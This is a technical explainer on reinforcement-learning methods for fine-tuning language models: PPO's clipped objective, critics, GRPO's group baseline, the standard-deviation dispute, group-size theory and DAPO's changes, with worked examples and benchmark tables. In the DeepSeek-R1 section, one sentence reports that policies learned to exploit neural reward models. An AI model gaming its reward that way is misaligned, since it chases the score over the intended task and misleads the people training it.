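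$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[f(a)] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\, f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho\, f(a)], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

The weight $\rho$ is the importance ratio. If a token had probability 0.2 under the old policy that sampled it and has probability 0.3 under the new one, its weight is 1.5, because the new policy would choose it 1.5 times as often.

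For a whole answer the exact weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, and this product behaves badly. Given the text so far, each ratio averages to 1 under the old policy. If its variance is $v$, the average of its square is $1+v$. If $v$ is the same at every position, the squares multiply along the answer, so over $T$ tokens the variance of the product is

$$(1+v)^T - 1.$$

If ratios typically differ from 1 by about 3% ($v = 0.001$), the variance for an answer of 3,000 tokens is 19. If they differ by 10% ($v = 0.01$), it is about nine trillion. Almost all answers then have a weight near zero, and the estimate depends on a few answers with enormous weights, which a batch of 256 rollouts probably won't contain.

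PPO avoids the product by weighting each token with its own ratio only. It starts from the surrogate objective

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\rho_t\, \hat A_t\,].$$

The ratio corrects for changes in how often the policy chooses token $t$, but not for changes in how often it reaches the text before that token or how it continues afterwards. At the first step all ratios are 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The surrogate tracks the expected reward less closely as the policy moves further from the old one. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), therefore limited the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which requires a more complicated optimiser. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate that limit without the computation that TRPO's second-order methods require.

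### The clipped objective

PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value suggested in 2017, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. (DAPO later made them unequal.) The minimum makes the effect depend on the sign of the advantage:

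| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no gradient |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | probability goes up |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | probability goes down |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no gradient |

In the first row, a good token has already become 30% more likely. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. The same is true in the last row, where a bad token has already become 30% less likely. In the two middle rows, the ratio has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates on other tokens, and the tokens keep their gradient, which pushes the ratio back. If PPO clipped the ratio without taking the minimum, these tokens would also lose their gradient, and the error would remain.

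Clipping biases the gradient estimate because it drops only the terms that would push the policy further in the direction the advantage favours. More rollouts don't remove this bias.

Clipping also does not keep the ratio inside the range. It acts only once the ratio is outside, so a single large step can take a token's ratio from 1.1 to 1.5. The objective is flat there, so it does not pull the ratio back to 1.2. The ratio may keep changing, because all tokens share the same weights and the others still have gradients. A KL penalty, by contrast, has a gradient that pulls the policy back as it moves away.

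The original evidence for clipping comes from very small networks. Schulman and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 units on seven simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds for each task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and 0.70 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because one task scored far below the random policy. The best penalty on KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch averaged 0.74.

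So these tasks clearly required some restraint on the policy updates, but the case for clipping over a penalty is much weaker. The results on 49 Atari games are also mixed. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, but over the last 100 episodes an older algorithm, ACER, had the highest in 28 games and PPO in 19.

The 2017 paper also includes an optional entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across its possible actions, but the robot experiments did not use it.

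### Is the critic worth its cost?

According to Choi and colleagues, a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that fine-tuning from a strong model does not need PPO, and that simpler REINFORCE-style methods are enough. The small scores of most tokens in a pretrained model give this argument some support, and a robot controller that starts from random weights lacks that advantage.

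Long reasoning is harder because the uncertain tokens add up. A bad critic also does the most harm there, as the example with token 600 shows. ByteDance's VAPO (2025) kept the critic and reported that training it better improved long reasoning.

The critic's target also moves, because each update changes the policy's success rates and the critic has to catch up. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, measured this lag on three models during training. They scored a conventional critic on how well it ranked the problems a policy went on to solve above those it failed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The critic scored between 0.64 and 0.73 during the first pass through the data, and between 0.83 and 0.90 over all of training.

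Their alternative is a separate model that receives a list of problems with the policy's recent results on them and predicts its success on a new problem. When the policy changes, the list is updated and the model needs no further training. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 in the first pass and 0.88 to 0.91 overall, so most of its advantage comes early. But it predicts from the prompt alone, so it can't be used to identify which token in an answer mattered.

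Choi and colleagues' algorithm, POISE, uses a linear regression to predict the policy's success rate on a prompt. The regression's inputs are the policy's own internal activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, and the average token entropy. To keep the gradient unbiased, POISE samples two answers per prompt and computes the baseline for each from the activations of the other. On seven maths tests, POISE averaged 50.1%, against 40.7% for a version that used each answer's own activations.

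The experiments compared several algorithms on problems from six fields, including maths, code and logic, with the same number of rollouts per update. RLOO uses the reward of the other rollout as the baseline, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses the average reward over a group. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
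| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

PPO did better than both methods without a learned baseline, though its critic also used extra computation. One likely reason is that a critic supplies a baseline from a single rollout, so the batch can contain more problems. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues compared one rollout per prompt with eight, keeping the baselines and the total number of rollouts fixed. Gradient variance, estimated from the optimiser's running averages, was higher with eight rollouts per prompt at every step, and the difference was larger when the problems came from many fields. The variance formula in the previous section predicts this.

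POISE's lead over PPO is less solid. On Qwen3-4B, it comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3 and PPO averaged 13.5. Across the other 15 benchmarks, PPO was ahead by about 0.2 points.

POISE also predicted success on new problems better than a separate critic did, with a smaller average error in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The test somewhat favoured POISE, because the critic was given only the prompt while the regression also used activations from an answer, and because 4,096 training examples are few for a full-size network.

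POISE gives every token in an answer the same advantage, yet it performed about as well as a token-level critic. This suggests that, on single answers to maths and code problems, current critics gain little from their main theoretical strength, which is estimating a separate advantage for each token. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the critic has to learn the value of every partial answer from one reward at the end, while the policy keeps changing.

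### Tasks with several turns

In conversations and tool-use tasks, part of the text comes from outside the policy. If another speaker refuses an offer or a search returns nothing, the chance of success drops even if the policy's last message was fine. A critic's baseline for the next turn takes this new text into account, which an average over a group of whole conversations can't do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, work out what this costs. Let $G_m$ be the reward still to come at turn $m$, $V(h_m)$ its expected value given the conversation $h_m$ so far, and $b_m$ the baseline from the group average. As with single answers, the squared error of the baseline adds to the noise, here once for every turn and weighted by the squared norm of the score $S_m$ of the model's message. If the size of the score is unrelated to whether the reward turns out above or below expectation,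 and contributions from different turns are uncorrelated, then for a large group, before GRPO rescales the advantages,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{group}} \approx \mathrm{Var}_{\text{critic}} + \sum_m \mathbb{E}\left[\|S_m\|^2 \big(V(h_m) - b_m\big)^2\right].$$

For example, suppose a negotiation either passes or fails, and halfway through the other side either warms to the proposal or turns against it, with equal probability. The chance of success is then 0.9 or 0.1, while the group average stays at 0.5. For a message after that point, the reward-dependent part of the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ with an accurate critic. With the group baseline, which is off by 0.4 in either case, it is $0.09 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$, about 2.8 times as large.

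A real critic also makes errors, which contribute to the variance in the same form. In this example, the critic would lose its advantage only if its estimates were typically off by 0.4 or more. Wang and colleagues also point out that longer conversations don't necessarily widen the relative gap, because the noise that remains with a perfect critic also grows with the number of turns. Their calculation leaves out clipping and the bias from $\lambda < 1$.

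In their own training they treat each message as one action and set $\lambda = 0.95$. The discount then applies per turn instead of per token, so an outcome 19 turns later still has a weight of 0.38. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on social situations such as negotiations reached the conversation's goal 9.9 percentage points more often with PPO than with a multi-turn version of GRPO using the same rewards. The result agrees with the calculation, but it comes from one model playing against one opponent, GPT-5.5. The rewards also included a score for every message, which gives a critic much more to learn from than a single pass or fail at the end.

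## GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is PPO with an average in place of the critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline for all of them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method along with a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers dropped the critic because it takes extra memory and compute and is hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token.

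For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Every token of the answer gets this same advantage, which is used in PPO's clipped objective. GRPO makes the KL penalty a separate term in the objective. The RLHF version of PPO subtracts the penalty from each token's reward, which would complicate the advantage calculation in GRPO.

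The first version of GRPO scored answers with a trained reward model rather than a verifiable reward. DeepSeek argued that comparison within a group suits reward models because they are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. With 64 answers per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, GRPO raised the language model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

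*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to much longer answers. For reasoning tasks, it also replaced the reward model with rules, because DeepSeek had found that policies learn to exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. The company trained one model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, rewarding correct answers and the required format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, later raised to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, pass@1 on AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This gain reflects the whole recipe, including a very strong base model, so it is little evidence of how much GRPO itself contributed.

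For R1 itself, DeepSeek set the clipping range $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. This puts the limits on the importance ratio at −9 and 11, and the lower limit has no effect because the ratio is never negative. DeepSeek reports that a lower $\epsilon$ can cut off the gradient for many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable.

### One group of eight

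Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the *other* answers as the baseline and does not divide by anything:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

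For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so the advantage is $1 - 1/7 = 0.857$. For an incorrect answer, two of the other seven are correct, so the advantage is $-2/7 = -0.286$.

| Advantage | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.750 | −0.250 |
| RLOO | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The RLOO values are 8/7 times those in the first row. In general the factor is $G/(G-1)$, because the group mean is made up of one part the answer's own reward and $G-1$ parts the leave-one-out mean:

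$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which biases the gradient. This bias is harmless because it shrinks the expected gradient by the same factor on every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

Dividing by $\sigma$ is different, because $\sigma$ changes from group to group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the division does to a single group. Let $k$ answers be correct, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average scores of the correct and incorrect ones. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, the correct answers have advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and the incorrect ones $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaging advantage times score over the group multiplies the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ by $k(G-k)/G^2$ and divides it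 by $\sigma$. Since $k(G-k)/G^2$ is just $\sigma^2$, what remains is

$$\hat g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

This makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, with strength $\sigma$. Subtracting only the mean gives a strength of $\sigma^2$. In the example, the strength is 0.433 with the division and 0.1875 without it.

GRPO combines the answers to one prompt into a single update direction, however large the group is. While training a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Mishra and colleagues stacked each answer's contribution to the update into a matrix and measured its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of its size. The effective rank stayed near 2 for groups of two, four and eight, although eight answers could have spread over seven directions. They conclude that extra answers refine the estimate without adding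 new directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups.

### Silent groups

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The group then contributes no reward gradient, though a KL penalty still would. The formula for the advantage becomes zero divided by zero, so *AgentMath* (2025), a maths system that uses tools, adds a small constant to $\sigma$, which makes the advantage zero.

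With success rate $p$, the probability of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At $G = 8$, this probability is 66% for $p = 0.05$ and 0.8% for $p = 0.5$. Easy prompts are as bad as hard ones, so $p = 0.95$ also gives 66%. If developers keep only problems with success rates of 20 to 80%, the probability is at most 17%.

With RLOO, a group whose answers all get the same reward contributes zero gradient. This doesn't bias the gradient estimate as long as the zeros are included in the average, but it wastes the group's rollouts, which take most of the compute in long reasoning. DAPO therefore discards these groups and samples others in their place.

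Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems published with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Treating these frequencies as success rates, they found that 44% of groups would be silent at $G = 8$, 32% at $G = 16$ and 17% at $G = 64$. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43% at $G = 8$. These figures are for one fixed model on an unfiltered collection, so a training run could have a much higher or lower rate.

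They also describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because the model either never or always solved them. This claim is too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, and a large enough group would contain a success.

The share of silent groups also changes as the policy improves. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable weight that sets its success rate, starting from the Big-Math frequencies. The share rose towards 100% over training as more prompts reached a success rate near 1.

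### The dispute over the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the mean but does not divide by $\sigma$. According to Bay and Yearick, the paper objects that dividing by $\sigma$ causes a difficulty bias, giving very easy and very hard questions too much weight compared with medium ones.

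For large groups one can say exactly what the division does. The group's standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update on a prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$, the ordinary expected reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit this result to Davis and Recht (2025).

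The arcsine objective weights a small gain in success rate by 2 at $p = 0.5$ and by 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$. Going from 1% to 6% or from 94% to 99% is worth almost three times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The division therefore favors very easy prompts as well as very hard ones, and describing it only as help for hard prompts is misleading.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that the division gives more weight to prompts with uncertain rewards. This is compatible with the difficulty bias, because they are describing the size of the update, while the difficulty bias concerns the weight on a gain in $p$. For the same contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, the update for a prompt with $p = 0.05$ is 44% as large as for one with $p = 0.5$ with the division, and 19% as large without it. Extreme prompts thus gain influence relative to Dr. GRPO but still have less than medium ones.

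Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt every time. The choice between them matters when the policy hasn't reached that point or can't reach it, because improving on one prompt may then make it worse on another. The argument for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, is that pass@1 is the usual measure of success and only the undivided objective maximises it. The argument for dividing is that it gives more weight to prompts that the policy rarely solves.

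The extra weight also adds noise. If all score norms are equal, the noise from one rollout with baseline $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and dividing the advantage by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ makes the noise the same for every prompt. A prompt with $p = 0.05$ then adds as much noise as one with $p = 0.5$, but its squared signal is only 19% as large for the same difference in scores.

At common group sizes, dividing by the standard deviation makes much less difference than the formula suggests, because most groups on very easy or very hard prompts have identical rewards and contribute no gradient. Bay and Yearick calculated that, with very large groups, Big-Math prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

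In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. Since $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles each update, so larger steps may explain part of this gap. Each simulated prompt also has its own parameter, so progress on one can't help or harm another, as it can in a language model. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight on hard prompts improves results on new problems.

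### Dividing by the length of the answer

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, which multiplies each answer's contribution by $1/|y_i|$. The policy gradient does not have this factor, because the score of an answer is the sum of its token scores.

In the group of eight, each incorrect answer has an advantage of −0.58. If one of them has 200 tokens, each token gets −0.0029. If another has 2,000 tokens, each gets −0.00029, a penalty ten times smaller. Training therefore discourages short incorrect answers more than long ones, which can make incorrect answers longer. Among correct answers the effect on length is reversed, because training encourages short ones more than long ones. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias.

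Dividing by length does lower gradient noise, because long answers have the noisiest gradients and the division reduces their influence. But it also introduces a bias that more rollouts do not remove.

Two papers that report results for "GRPO" may have trained with different gradients, because papers normalise the objective differently. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows DAPO and divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has equal weight. *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), another project on tool use in maths, keep both of the original divisions. *DeepSeek-R1* writes its objective in terms of whole answers, without a length factor.

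### The comparison with an oracle

How much does GRPO lose by estimating the baseline from a handful of answers? Zhou and colleagues answer this with the theory of U-statistics, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding developed in 1948. A U-statistic of order two is the average of some symmetric function over all pairs in a sample. Without the division by $\sigma$, and with the leave-one-out mean as baseline, the gradient on one prompt has this form:

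$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_i - S_j)(r_i - r_j),$$

where $S_i$ is the score of answer $i$. A pair contributes only if one answer is correct and the other is not. In the group of eight with two correct answers, 12 of the 28 pairs do.

Hoeffding's theory splits such an average into uncorrelated parts. One part is the true gradient, another is the noise that would remain if the exact success rate $p$ were the baseline, and the last comes from estimating $p$. This gives

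$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \nabla J_x\|^2 = \frac{V_x}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right),$$

where $V_x$ is the variance of a single rollout's contribution with baseline $p$. An algorithm that knew $p$ for every prompt, which Zhou and colleagues call the oracle, would have only the error $V_x/G$. "Asymptotically equivalent" means that the remaining term becomes negligible as $G$ grows. For equal score norms, the error of the leave-one-out mean adds a fraction $1/(G-1)$ to the reward-dependent part of the noise, which is 14% with eight answers and 1.6% with 64.

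The oracle gives the chance of success at the start of an answer but not after each token, so the result does not show that GRPO matches PPO with a perfect critic.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error. The claim requires that an answer's squared score norm be uncorrelated with its reward, given the prompt, which is the equal-norm condition again. They defend this assumption by pointing to the success of PPO and similar algorithms, which is indirect evidence at best.

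The results on the trained policy need stronger assumptions. The expected reward must be a smooth function of the weights, and the squared gradient must be at least some fixed multiple of the gap between the current and best possible expected reward. The second condition can be hard to meet with pass-or-fail rewards. The gradient on a prompt is $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers. For the same $\Delta$, the squared gradient at $p = 0.001$ is about 60,000 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, although the gap is twice as large. The theory is therefore least convincing for problems the policy almost never solves.

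An extension covers division by $\sigma$, the reuse of rollouts and the KL penalty, but not division by length. For large groups, the main noise term still matches that of an oracle, but the objective is now the arcsine objective. Reusing rollouts adds a bias that grows with the learning rate and the number of updates per batch.

Zhou and colleagues support the central claim with an experiment that measured gradient error on 500 arithmetic questions, using three versions of a half-billion-parameter model. In every case, the error was largest with no baseline. The group baseline's error was close to the oracle's with eight answers per question, and almost indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64.

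### How large a group should be

Larger groups bring the baseline closer to the oracle's, but for a fixed number of rollouts they also mean fewer prompts. Bay and Yearick's rule for group size leaves this trade-off out. They compare GRPO's average update on a one-weight prompt with its large-group limit and ask how large $G$ must be to reach a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of that limit. Their approximate answer is

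$$G \ge \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\, p(1-p)}.$$

The exact number of answers needed for the average update to reach 95% of the limit is 11 at $p = 0.5$, 36 at $p = 0.1$ and 69 at $p = 0.05$. The approximation gives only 53 at $p = 0.05$ because it underestimates the effect of silent groups. With eight answers at $p = 0.05$, the average update reaches 54% of the limit.

The rule is useful only to someone who wants the arcsine objective. RLOO's gradient estimate is correct on average at any group size, so it does not have this shortfall. The rule also does not measure noise, which usually limits training.

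Zhou and colleagues do include the trade-off. For $n$ prompts with $G$ answers each, the error of the whole batch's gradient depends on three constants. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, a follow-up that shares three authors with the first paper, give the exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \nabla J\|^2 = \frac{c_1}{n} + \frac{c_2}{nG} + \frac{c_3}{nG(G-1)}.$$

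Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ is the average noise of one rollout with the oracle's baseline, and $c_3$ is the price of estimating that baseline. With the total $N = nG$ fixed, the error is proportional to

$$c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1},$$

which is lowest at $G^\star = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. The original paper had $G(G-1)$ replaced by $G^2$, which gives $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. In both versions the best group size does not depend on the total number of rollouts.

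Zhou and colleagues called this group size universal and tested it in training. With 1,024 rollouts per step on GSM8K, a group size of 32 gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest. But they ran each setting only five times, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per step and 128 with 4,096. With 4,096 rollouts, the scores for all six group sizes were between 76.7% and 77.6%, so the ranking may well be due to chance.

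Gong and colleagues measured how gradient error depends on $G$ at several points in training and found that the best group size changes with the dataset and the training step. They estimated the constants at step 150, using only the weights in the last four of the model's 28 layers. The ratio $c_3/c_1$ was 7 for converting numbers between bases, which puts the best group size at about 4, and 291 for GSM8K, which puts it at about 18.

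The table uses the published ratios to estimate how much squared error a poor choice adds compared with the optimum.

| Group size | Base conversion | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 0% | 19% |
| 8 | 20% | 4% |
| 16 | 74% | 0% |
| 32 | 188% | 2% |
| 64 | 420% | 10% |

On GSM8K, any group size from 8 to 32 gives an error within 4% of the minimum, which helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found so few significant differences there. On base conversion, a group size of 64 gives about five times the minimum error.

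To choose $G$ during training, Gong and colleagues draw a separate pilot sample at steps 0, 25 and 50, then every 50 steps. $c_1$ is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the noise. The noise makes prompts look more different than they are, so the simplest estimate of $c_1$ is too high and leads to groups that are too small. Subtracting the expected excess can bring the estimate down to zero or below, and the formula then gives the largest group allowed. Their pessimistic estimator adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated error of each group size, which penalizes large groups most. Its gradient error, averaged over seven tasks, was lower than that of both alternatives in 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes.

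The benefit for the trained model is less certain. Gong and colleagues report that adaptive groups generally gave the highest accuracy on GSM8K and the synthetic tasks, averaged over five runs. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths and tested it on ten benchmarks. Adaptive groups averaged 45.1%, against 44.5% for a fixed size of 64, 44.2% for 16 and 41.4% for 32. The theory doesn't explain why 32 would do worse than both 16 and 64, so chance differences between runs may be as large as three points. The adaptive method's lead of less than one point over a fixed size of 64 is therefore weak evidence. The method also added 7 to 10% to training time. It gives every prompt in a batch the same number of answers, and Gong and colleagues suggest that using larger groups for prompts with more variable rewards could make better use of the rollouts.

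## DAPO: entropy collapse reported, and clipping changed

After DeepSeek published the R1 recipe, other groups had trouble matching its results. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report that they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model with plain GRPO and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper left out important details, so they looked for problems in their own runs and changed GRPO to fix them. The resulting algorithm, decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization (DAPO), reached 50%.

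DAPO's training data are about 17,000 maths problems from websites and competitions. Formulas are hard for a program to check, so a language model rewrote the problems to have whole numbers as answers. Where the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, for example, the new problem asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. With GRPO's normalisation, this gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. For each batch, the policy generates 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The optimiser then takes 16 steps, each on a different sixteenth of the 8,192 rollouts. There is no KL penalty.

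Policy entropy fell quickly under plain GRPO, and in some groups the sampled answers became nearly identical. Such answers usually get the same reward, which leaves the group with no learning signal, so entropy collapse also weakens the gradient. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to PPO's clipping rule.

### Equal limits and rare tokens

With PPO's usual clipping range of 0.2, a rewarded token that starts at probability 0.01 stops receiving a gradient once its probability rises above 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and clipping never stops its rise because a probability can't exceed 1.

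The difference is easiest to see in the logits. The table shows how far a token's logit can rise before the token reaches the limit, if all other logits stay fixed.

| Probability when sampled | Allowed rise, upper limit 0.2 | Allowed rise, upper limit 0.28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | unlimited | unlimited |

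With 16 optimiser steps per batch, a rare token can lose its gradient after the first few steps, while a common one keeps rising. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change called Clip-Higher. The difference is small within one batch, but it compounds because every new batch resets the ratios to 1. A token whose probability rose exactly to the limit in each batch would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one. Yu and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.2 because relaxing it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

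DAPO reports that tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tokens with a probability above 0.83 can't reach the limit at all. Entropy also stayed higher during training after the limit was raised, which is stronger evidence.

### Refilling the batch

DAPO's other main change, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward, since they contribute no gradient, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Without refilling, fewer and fewer prompts would contribute to each update as the policy improves.

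To see what this does to the noise, let $q$ be the share of silent groups. Let $\mu$ be the average gradient of the other groups and $m$ their average squared gradient norm. An ordinary batch of $n$ prompts has an average gradient of $(1-q)\mu$. When noise is much larger than signal, its variance is about $(1-q)m/n$, so the ratio of noise to squared signal is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,m/n}{(1-q)^2\|\mu\|^2} = \frac{1}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m}{n\|\mu\|^2}.$$

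Refilling the batch removes the factor $1/(1-q)$. It doesn't change the update's average direction, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to it. But filling the batch takes $n/(1-q)$ prompts on average, and an ordinary batch of that size would have the same ratio. Dynamic sampling is therefore no more efficient per rollout, and it holds the noise steady by sampling more prompts when silent groups become more common.

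Bay and Yearick estimated that 32% of groups of 16 would be silent. At that rate, filling DAPO's batch takes about 12,000 rollouts instead of 8,192, and at 80% it would take five times 8,192. Yu and colleagues report that total training time barely changed, because generation time depends mostly on the longest answers and training needed fewer steps. They also say that DAPO beat DeepSeek's result in half the training steps, but the step count doesn't include the discarded rollouts.

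### What each change added

DAPO makes two further changes to handle answers that run past the maximum length. Treating them all as failures adds noise to the reward, because it penalises sound reasoning that is merely too long. Overlong filtering drops these answers from the update. A soft penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. DAPO also weights all tokens in a group equally instead of averaging within each answer first.

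| Training | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + upper limit of 0.28 | 38 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Each row keeps the changes above it, so the gains depend on the order in which the changes were added. The higher clipping limit, which was meant to fix entropy collapse, added only two points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem. Dynamic sampling added eight points, but it also used more rollouts per step. Yu and colleagues averaged each score over 32 attempts, which reduces the noise in measuring a finished model but not the differences between training runs.

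### Entropy and accuracy under different limits

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025, revised July 2026) tested the clipping limits separately in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems with GRPO, varying the limits and the number of optimiser steps per batch. The scores below are averages over five maths tests, with 64 answers per problem.

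| Training | Policy entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, two steps | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, four steps | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower limit widened to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower limit narrowed to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
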